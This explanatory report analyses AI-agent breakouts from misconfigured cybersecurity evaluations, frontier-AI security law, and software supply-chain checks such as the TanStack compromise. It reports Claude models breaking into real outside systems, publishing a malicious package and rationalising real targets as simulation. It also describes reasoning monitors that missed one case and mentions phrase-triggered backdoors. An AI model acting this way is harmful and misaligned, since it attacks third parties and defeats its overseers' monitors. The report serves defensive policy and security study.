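OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, it had found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic disclosed in September after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as severe.

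All four happened in tests built by the same partner, the security company Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached several hundred rows of live data.
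- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious PyPI package that Vuksan cites. In about an hour 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

No model had to find an unknown flaw to get out of its test environment, and in the first three incidents that Anthropic reported, the models got into their targets by basic means such as weak passwords. A requirement to check that the environment is sealed before each test would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic itself believes that isolation would have been enough. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the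 configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and run a live monitor that can end the test.

Detection was worse than at OpenAI. Nobody noticed the January break-in until August, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI took only a week, but it had help from Hugging Face, which had caught the intruder and said so publicly.

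Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. The models had seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. By September the company thought the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

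Monitors that read a model's reasoning, in which OpenAI has confidence, can fail. When Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A separate live monitor, which can block an action before the model carries it out, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests. A rule that only requires "monitoring" could therefore leave a company with a tool that fails when the model is most mistaken.

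### Ordinary failure, or practice left behind?

Some security professionals see nothing fundamentally new in these cases. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI case as mainly a containment problem and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic's incidents fit this reading almost perfectly. Much of the OpenAI case does too, including the shared login, the ignored alert and the hasty restart. Even on 19 July, the agents escaped from the package server's container to the host machine through a Linux flaw that was already public.

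Others think ordinary security practices are no longer enough for these models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". Both companies have conflicting interests in how people interpret these events. A developer may prefer to blame a remarkable model rather than a careless team, but it may also be reluctant to tell regulators that its models are hard to control.

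The events of 5 to 8 July are the best evidence for this second view. OpenAI's staff did much of what a competent team does after a break-in, but agents still found new flaws in the repaired server within a day of the tests resuming. Human attackers sometimes find flaws that quickly, but rarely in a system whose owner has just rebuilt it. The agents also had computing resources that few attackers can match. JFrog puts the computation behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours, which is more than 340 years on a single chip. That makes it hard to say how much of the result came from the model's skill and how much from the number of attempts.

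The ordinary reading explains more of the evidence, because each of the five incidents depended on an outside connection that a stricter configuration would have removed. But the July repair shows that the margin for error has shrunk. Teams could often get away with a forgotten connection or an early restart before, but they probably can't when hundreds of agents are searching for a way out. This is mostly an argument for regulators to require familiar controls in test environments, which both companies had guarded less carefully than their products, and to make developers show that the controls work before a dangerous test begins.

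An escape from an environment with no outside connection would be much stronger evidence that containment itself is failing. Anthropic checked recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes and found models that exploited configuration mistakes, but none that broke through the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems.

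## What AI developers are required to protect

Four sets of rules require frontier developers to protect their models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. They deal mainly with model weights and much less with test environments like the ones that failed in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California's law was the only one of the four that a regulator could enforce. The EU's duties had applied for almost a year, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, about three weeks after the breach.

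| Law | When its security duties begin | Who has them | What they owe on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish their security practices and follow them |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, but the description must be "in detail" |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly outside audit |
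| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Adequate protection for models and the hardware they run on |

The dates come from a comparison that METR updated in July 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) spells out the EU's general duty for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that its own methods are adequate. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may get more requests for information.

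### Operations and revenue

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. So a developer can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens.

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that sell their models in all three states and in Europe. Alder trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Birch, a start-up, trains a model with 2 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Cedar uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a first training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded,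 for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

| Company | Operations | Revenue last year | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | Do not apply | Applies |
| Birch | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | $80 million | Apply, but without the framework duty | Applies |
| Cedar | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $700 million | Apply in full | Applies |

Cedar exceeds the threshold only because the state laws count later training as well as the first run. If Cedar had started from another company's published weights, it would be less clear whether it exceeded the threshold. California's law counts the original run towards the model's size, but defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used".

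Birch must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the state laws only require large developers to write the framework that covers the security of weights, so they don't require Birch to secure its model, even though it took twice as much computation as Cedar's. They would if a company with $10 billion in revenue took control of Birch, because affiliates' revenue counts towards whether a developer is large. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed.

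The EU's threshold could instead cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest it quickly, or consider measures other than computation, including capability. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can already exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

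The Code also has a capability test, which exempts from its security commitment any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Alder might qualify for this exemption. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It will cover more companies each time somebody publishes the weights of a strong model.

### Which harms count

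The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

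That last condition narrows the definition considerably. If a gang stole Cedar's weights and used the model to do $2 billion of damage to hospitals, the attack would probably fall outside the definition as long as humans supervised it throughout. The Code, which has no such condition, covers the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", whoever directs them. It also includes a category for the manipulation of large populations.

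Under the state laws, Cedar would still have to describe how it protects its weights, because that is a separate item in the framework. But the framework must also explain how Cedar tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them, and the narrow definition gives Cedar a reason to look for models that attack on their own and pay less attention to models that make human attackers more capable. The evidence from ExploitGym and Glasswing concerns both capabilities.

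### Keeping a promise and meeting a target

California's law requires Cedar to follow whatever security practices it publishes, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is nearly identical on this point. A framework covers ten topics, including the use of outside standards, incident response and the internal use of models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

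Under the Code, Cedar must first set a security goal, stating which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. Cedar must then put in place measures that achieve the goal and, before the model goes on the market, explain to the AI Office how they do so. Even if Cedar followed its own announced practices exactly, it would fall short if those practices would not stop a criminal group.

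The security goal has its own weaknesses. The measure that defines it doesn't distinguish between levels of skill among outsiders or insiders, and it doesn't mention foreign states, though a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect attacks from them. The AI Office also needs staff who can judge the explanation, and the drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people. The public learns less than it does under California's rules, which require a developer to publish the framework itself on its website. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

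### Do the state laws reward vagueness?

A law that binds companies to their promises gives them a reason to promise little, because the company with the better security runs the greater legal risk. Cedar's framework could say that "staff can copy model weights only where their work requires it," or that "no more than 20 people can copy model weights, and a second person approves each copy." Under the second wording, Cedar would breach its framework and risk a fine if a manager let a twenty-first engineer copy weights. Under the first, Cedar would stay in compliance even if 400 people had permission.

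California had considered a firmer rule in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required cybersecurity protections before training began, as well as annual audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Defenders of the state laws can point to several provisions that limit the problem. All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Cedar would risk violating them if it called its access "strictly limited" while 400 people had it. California's framework describes how a developer "approaches" each topic, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the topic. The bill also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that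 can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the bill as part of the RAISE Act.

A large developer will rarely be able to write a framework for California alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers operate their models in all three states. The strictest wording may therefore shape a single framework for the whole country.

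It is less certain how much Illinois' audit will help. The law firm Cooley sees it as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. METR reads it as a procedural check on whether the company wrote, published and followed a framework. METR's reading is closer to the statute, which requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks. An auditor could truthfully find that Cedar had kept a vague promise. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and may see everything the company redacted from its published documents.

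All three states let a developer redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity, as long as it describes what it removed as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. This removes the best excuse for vagueness, which is that detail helps attackers. Cedar could write the sentence about 20 people and black out the number.

The objection is correct about California's law alone, and nothing in the replies requires Cedar to write the second sentence before New York's law takes effect. The objection is weaker for a company that has signed the Code, because that company must have a real target anyway and would gain little by hiding it from California.

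### RAND's five levels

Security goals are easier to compare if everyone describes attackers the same way. To provide a common description, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorts attackers by the people, time and money they put into a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
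| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The steps between levels are uneven. Moving from level 4 to level 5 means defending against attackers with a budget a hundred times larger. In 2024 the RAND researchers thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that none would without government help.

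None of the four regimes makes a RAND level compulsory. The Code cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance that signatories can measure themselves against. The Code's minimum, protection against insiders and non-state outside attackers, seems closest to level 3 if "non-state" includes skilled syndicates as well as amateurs.

The leading developers' commitments stood at about the same level in 2026, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all accepted the minimum by signing. Some had been more specific a year earlier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its stronger protections were meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's numbers directly and recommended a higher level for models that could automate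 AI research than for models that could help with cyberattacks. These statements describe the companies' aims. The breaches of 2026 went through test environments and don't show whether anyone could have taken the weights.

The table is also out of date. It measures an attacker's strength by people and money, but AI models now let attackers do more with the same money. Judging by Mythos Preview's results on ExploitGym, one person with $10,000 and a similar model without filters may now be able to do some of what RAND expected from a team of ten. A developer that reached level 3 with the measures recommended in 2024 can't assume it still meets that level.

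### Three ways to limit who can copy the weights

Suppose 400 people at Cedar can copy its weights, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing their account to a thief. If the chances are independent, the probability that a thief gets at least one of these accounts in a year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If every copy also needs a second person's approval, the thief needs two of the 20 accounts, and the probability of getting at least two in the same year is about 0.4%.

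A prescriptive rule would legally limit access to the weights to 20 people, require two approvals, and require a check of the access list every six months. An inspector could verify compliance in an afternoon, but the rule may not stop attacks that the regulator didn't foresee. The malware in the TanStack attack stole credentials from employees' devices, and a training program has permission to read weights but isn't covered by a limit on people. A flaw in the approval software would make the 0.4% figure meaningless, because a thief could get in without anyone's account.

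An outcome-based rule would require Cedar to prevent a ten-person criminal group with six months and $1 million from copying the weights. Cedar could then keep 60 people on the list if it had machines that never let weights leave the building. It would also have to consider the training program and the approval software, since a thief could use either. But it is hard to tell whether Cedar meets the rule until someone steals the weights. An auditor can hire a team to attempt the theft, but a failed attempt is only evidence that this particular team couldn't do it.

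A risk-based rule makes the limit depend on what a thief could do with the model. Cedar might allow 200 people to copy a small translation model but only five to copy one that can break into hardened software. This concentrates protection on the most dangerous models, but it relies on Cedar's own capability tests, and Cedar saves money whenever a test rates a model as less capable. Epoch AI's account of the confusion over Mythos Preview, where testers had different versions, shows how even an honest company could misjudge a model's capabilities.

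The European Commission mixes all three in the Code. An appendix lists specific measures, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption, and a check at least every six months on who has access. The Code says the company should limit how many people have access but doesn't set a number. Each measure has an objective, and a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves it if it justifies the change to the AI Office. A signatory may also phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable.

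This is probably the best available design for a field that changes so fast, because the list gives a small company somewhere to start and the objectives keep a large one from treating the list as the whole job. But the regulator has to judge every substitute, which is a heavy burden. The states avoid that burden by letting the developer choose the style of rule. For example, Cedar's sentence about 20 people is a prescriptive rule that Cedar wrote for itself.

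### Internal models, test environments and suppliers

The state laws require a framework to cover practices that secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The term most naturally covers weights that the developer keeps private, even if it sells access to the model. A developer might argue that the duty ends when it starts selling access, which would leave the most widely used models unprotected. The Code avoids this ambiguity, because its duty to protect a model ends only when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them.

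State laws reach further than EU law on models that a company only uses internally. California defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". If the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, OpenAI had to explain in its framework how it handles this kind of behaviour, at least where it could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

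Late changes to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from what developers must publish, according to a legislative analysis. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead, according to California Legislature staff.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as Kodama and Chen quote it. The Code, however, covers a commercial model's whole life, including its development. In the July breach, the European rules would therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the research model that carried out most of it.

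No state law mentions test environments. The Code comes closer. It calls for "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation", but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying its own weights out, which is not what OpenAI's agents were doing. A company that gives its testers unusually deep access to a model must take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations", but this provision is also about the security of the model. Outside testers need proper information-security procedures of their own, which would apply to a partner such as Irregular. A regulator could combine these provisions with the Code's general duty to keep the risk of losing control of a model acceptable, and derive a duty to seal dangerous tests, but the Code does not state that duty explicitly. In California, the duty exists only if a developer's framework contains it.

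Suppliers get the least attention. In the state laws, "external parties" means people who might take the weights, which includes a supplier only if it tries to take them. A developer's framework must describe how it uses standards, so the developer could bind itself to check its suppliers by adopting a standard that requires such checks, but it may choose standards that don't. The Code requires regular patching, background checks on contractors who could reach the weights, and checks of training data for tampering. It also requires that software interfaces with access to the weights be reviewed either by security staff or by an automated process as strict as the one the company uses for its other sensitive code.

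That last measure might cover the volunteer's configuration package described earlier, because the package runs inside a program that reads weights. That depends on whether the company counts the package as part of the interface or reviews only the code its own engineers wrote. The measure probably would not have covered the package server that OpenAI's agents broke into, because that server did not need access to the weights. None of the four regimes requires a developer to list the outside software it runs or to find out who built it.

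## How software can be checked before it is trusted

Frontier developers have to choose their own checks to find out what is in the outside software they use, or who built it. Most of these checks come from ordinary software development, and each tests something narrow, such as whether a file has changed since somebody signed it. Passing such a check does not show that the file is safe to run, though it is easy to assume that it does.

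### From a maintainer's change to somebody else's computer

TanStack Router, a web library, reaches its users by a route that many npm packages share.

1. A maintainer merges a change into the project's source code on GitHub.
2. The merge starts the release workflow, a series of commands that runs on a temporary machine at GitHub. To save time, the machine restores a cache of dependencies from an earlier run. It then builds and tests the packages.
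3. If the tests pass, the workflow gets a short-lived token that proves which workflow it is. npm accepts the upload because TanStack has registered this workflow as a trusted publisher, so nobody has to keep a password that a thief could steal.
4. The workflow also signs a provenance record naming the repository, the workflow and the version of the source code. npm publishes the record with the package.
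5. A programmer elsewhere runs an install command. The installer chooses a version, downloads it and checks its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. It may then run a script that came with the package, before the programmer has used the package at all.

### What a list of components can catch

To make a software bill of materials (SBOM), a tool reads the files in which a project declares its dependencies and writes out a machine-readable list. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, give the seven items in the US government's minimum standard: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its relationship to other components, the list's author and the time of writing. An abbreviated entry for one TanStack package might look like this:

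```json
{
  "name": "@tanstack/react-router",
  "versionInfo": "1.169.5",
  "supplier": "NOASSERTION",
  "externalRefs": [{
    "referenceType": "purl",
    "referenceLocator": "pkg:npm/%40tanstack/react-router@1.169.5"
  }]
}
```

"NOASSERTION" means that the tool did not record a supplier. The last line is the most useful because a program can look up that identifier in a database of known flaws. The lookup needs an exact version. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched for one version of the Python package setuptools, they found two flaws. Without the version they found six, and a user would not have known which ones applied.

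They also generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects with GitHub's built-in tool. None met the US minimum requirements, because all lacked supplier information. For 600 of the projects, they worked out the real dependencies and counted how many of them each of four tools had found.

| Language | GitHub | Microsoft | Trivy | Syft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57% | 66% | 32% | 34% |
| Java | 38% | 98% | 55% | 37% |
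| JavaScript | 87% | 80% | 27% | 40% |

The Python row matters most to AI developers, who write much of their training code in Python. Even the best tool missed a third of the Python components, and fewer than half of the components it listed matched the real ones. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports similar results for Python, where the two best tools found 58.5% and 43.0% of packages. GitHub's tool does better on JavaScript projects, probably because all the tested projects had lockfiles, which record the exact version of every installed package.

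Even a complete and accurate SBOM would only help with flaws that somebody has already reported. It is mainly useful when a company learns that a particular version is dangerous and has to find every machine that runs it.

### Signatures and provenance

To sign a file, its publisher computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed and that somebody with the private key signed it, but not whether that person was honest or had stolen the key. After the TanStack attack exposed its signing certificates, OpenAI therefore worked with platform providers to stop any new notarisation (Apple's separate approval of an app) under the old Mac certificates. By default, macOS would then block a fake app even if it carried a genuine OpenAI signature.

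Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign software without keeping a long-lived key. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher proves its identity through an existing account or workflow, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. The signature goes into a public log, which shows who signed the file but not which registry delivered it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard, grades how far a user can rely on a package's provenance record. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

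| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, though anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also, builds that cannot affect one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

Few packages have signed build records. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four large registries, including npm and PyPI, and found them on 2.0–6.6% of packages. The share is higher among packages that people use. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled npm packages with regular releases and found signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random selection.

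A record helps only if somebody checks it, but strict checks can raise too many alarms. One check raises an alarm whenever the signer's identity changes. Santos-Grueiro found that this check would have raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, mostly because the certificate also names the source code's branch or release tag. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

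The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 would not install. A single release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of these failures. In a replay of 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials, the rule caught 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of origin. A company that turns the rule on should expect to make exceptions by hand, and the rule gives no protection for packages that never had evidence of origin.

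### Building it again

A build is reproducible if the same inputs (source code, tools and instructions) always produce the same file. Someone who distrusts the publisher's build can repeat it and check whether the result matches the published package. Solarin and colleagues point out that an outsider also has to find out what the inputs were, which registries like npm do not fully record because maintainers build their packages elsewhere.

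In one experiment, researchers used automated tools to try to rebuild 34,005 packages and compare the results with the published versions, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and documentation. Among npm packages without provenance, they completed a rebuild for 50.9%, and 52.9% of those matched, so about 27% passed overall. The equivalent figure for Crates.io, the Rust package registry, was about 65%. These rates slightly overstate how much of each registry can be reproduced, because the experiment excluded packages with no link to public source code.

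A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Treating it as strong evidence would mean investigating 471 of every 1,000 completed npm rebuilds. Solarin and colleagues traced most of the mismatches they examined to innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool or files that the release workflow had generated.

If registries made provenance compulsory, the packages that now lack it would probably not become much easier to verify. Packages with provenance did much better in the experiment, but the projects that publish it mostly had tidier build processes to begin with. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without using the provenance records, the records raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points.

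### Waiting and scanning

Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version, usually together with its hash, so that the installer keeps using that version until somebody changes it. This stops new malicious releases from reaching the project automatically, but it also stops fixes. When the project updates, a waiting period like the one OpenAI was introducing can hold back the newest versions.

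Waiting before installing a new release works because people usually find malicious releases quickly. The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's replay stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. Waiting also doesn't require knowing who published a package or how.

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. In the earlier hospital example, with 300 fixes a month, a one-day wait on every update adds 300 flaw-days and a seven-day wait adds 2,100. The extra six days would have stopped only four more malicious releases, so one day is the better choice for most software unless a company can let urgent fixes through early. A longer wait makes more sense for machines that hold model weights.

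GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has offered a waiting period since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 135 of 1,462 popular projects by the end of April 2026, most often set to seven days. None of the 135 had dropped it completely. Of the 92 whose motives were clear, 43 had added it because an automated checker warned them. Default settings and warnings seem to influence more people than advice does. The installer pnpm has since made a one-day wait its default, but it will still accept a version less than a day old if no older one fits.

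If everyone waited before installing a package, malware would probably be discovered only a little later, because much of the searching is done by people and programs that inspect packages without installing them. Tanaka and colleagues describe scanners that look for suspicious features in the code, compare the package with its public source, or flag warning signs such as install scripts and a maintainer's expired web domain. A scanner produces an alarm or a score that somebody then has to judge.

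Suppose a registry receives 20,000 new versions a day, of which 20 are malicious. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 219 alarms, and only 19 of them are real. Blocking every flagged package will frustrate a company's engineers. If the company only logs the alarms, it may install the malware before anybody reads them. A waiting period before installation gives people time to review the flagged packages.

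### The TanStack compromise

The attack of 11 May 2026 is a hard test for these checks because the attackers used the project's own release process. TanStack wrote the fullest account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces.

That morning an outsider proposed a change to TanStack Router. This automatically started a workflow that measured the library's size. The workflow built the outsider's code with access to the project's cache, and the code planted malicious files there. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, maintainers merged an unrelated change. The release workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the malware took the publishing token from the machine's memory. The tests failed, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran, but the malware uploaded packages directly to npm.

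Malicious versions of 42 packages, 84 in all, appeared between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. When one was installed, a script stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys, then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the malware spread to more than 170 packages, some of them published under the name of the French AI developer Mistral.

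The table compares the checks by what each would have done for a company that tried to install one of the 84 versions that evening.

| Check | Would it have stopped the installation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM and flaw database | No | The database entry appeared nearly five hours after the first upload |
| Signature | No | The attacker signed with TanStack's genuine release identity |
| Provenance from the expected repository and workflow | No | The record was accurate |
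| pnpm's rule against weaker evidence | No | The evidence was as strong as before |
| SLSA level 3 required | Yes, along with TanStack's honest releases | npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 |
| Independent rebuild | Probably, if somebody investigated the mismatch | The malicious script was not part of TanStack's source code |
| Pinned versions | Yes, until the next update | The installer would have kept the old version |
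| One-day wait | Yes | Outsiders reported the malware within about half an hour |
| Malware scan | Probably, if it ran before installation | The package contained a large, disguised script that ran at once |

The checks that failed were all checks of origin or of known flaws. According to SLSA, "A signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." Provenance records which workflow ran and on which source code. In this case the record was accurate, but it could not show that somebody else's code was also running inside the workflow.

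Some news reports said the packages carried level 3 provenance, which would have meant that SLSA's highest level had failed to prevent the attack. The SLSA project says a service that actually met level 3 would have stopped it, because such a service must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and keep signing secrets away from the build. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports the claim, since the attack needed both the poisoned cache and the stolen token. Level 3 would not help if an attacker persuaded maintainers to accept malicious source code, because the service would build that code as usual and issue an accurate record of the build.

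Provenance can still help detect malicious releases. In Santos-Grueiro's census of more than 4,000 malicious npm versions, 119 came through a project's own trusted publisher. Most attackers seem to go around the official workflow, and missing provenance can expose them if the package had it before, but only 17.5% of the attacked packages had it.

After an attack on another npm package, axios, at the end of March, OpenAI sped up the introduction of several controls, including a waiting period and software to validate the provenance of new packages. Provenance checks would have accepted the TanStack malware, but a waiting period would have blocked it. Six weeks after the axios attack, OpenAI still hadn't applied the waiting period to the two devices that were infected.

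The strong result for waiting periods depends partly on luck. TanStack's maintainers did not notice the attack themselves, and they say that a more careful attacker, whose malware didn't break the tests, could have gone undetected for hours longer. SLSA adds that an alert for packages published from failed workflow runs could have caught the attack within minutes. The figures are also biased because Santos-Grueiro could only replay attacks that somebody had discovered. Malware that stays inactive for a month would pass a seven-day wait. Attackers have shown this kind of patience before. Those who planted a hidden entry point in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 first spent a long time winning its maintainer's trust.

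### Models as files, and as choosers of software

AI developers also download models, and loading one can be as risky as installing a package. Pickle, a traditional way to save Python data, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions, including one that runs commands on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file may therefore run the attacker's code with the loading program's permissions.

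Loading a model from a pickle file can run code hidden in the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some models still come with their own Python code, which the user has to approve, and approving it carries the same risk as installing any other package. A scanner can search pickle files for dangerous function calls, but it is safer to refuse pickle files wherever an alternative exists.

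A file that contains only numbers can still do harm. Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. No malware scanner would find this, because the file contains no malicious program, only the model's weights. Finding it requires testing the model's behaviour, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never trigger it.

Model signing works much like package signing. The publisher hashes every file in the model, signs the list of hashes, and lets users check their copies against it. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, downloaders could have checked for tampering themselves if publishers had signed their models with keys kept outside Hugging Face. A signature confirms only that the weights are the publisher's, so a model with hidden behaviour would still pass the check if the publisher had trained that behaviour in or failed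 to notice it.

Independent rebuilding is hardly an option for large models, because nobody will repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations to check a download, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Users therefore have to rely more on records. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can list models, datasets, software frameworks and settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that compiles such a list from running AI services and marks whether each detail was declared, inferred or left unresolved. These labels are useful because ordinary SBOM tools are often wrong. The paper also warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe.

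Coding agents create a different problem because they choose dependencies themselves. An agent may believe a malicious package's documentation, as in the cryptocurrency case Vuksan described. It may also invent a plausible package name, which an attacker can then register. The fake package can have a valid signature and truthful provenance that points to the attacker's repository. SLSA says that provenance protects against impostor packages because they cannot show the genuine source. This works only if somebody has already decided which source is genuine, and an agent that has just picked an unfamiliar package has no known source to compare it with.

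The most practical control is to let agents install only packages the company has approved, with a waiting period for anything new. The company then has to protect the server that holds the approved packages, which is where OpenAI's containment failed in July. People who review an agent's work also need to be careful. The TanStack attacker labelled the malicious commit with the name "claude" and a made-up address, perhaps because maintainers are used to seeing changes from coding agents.

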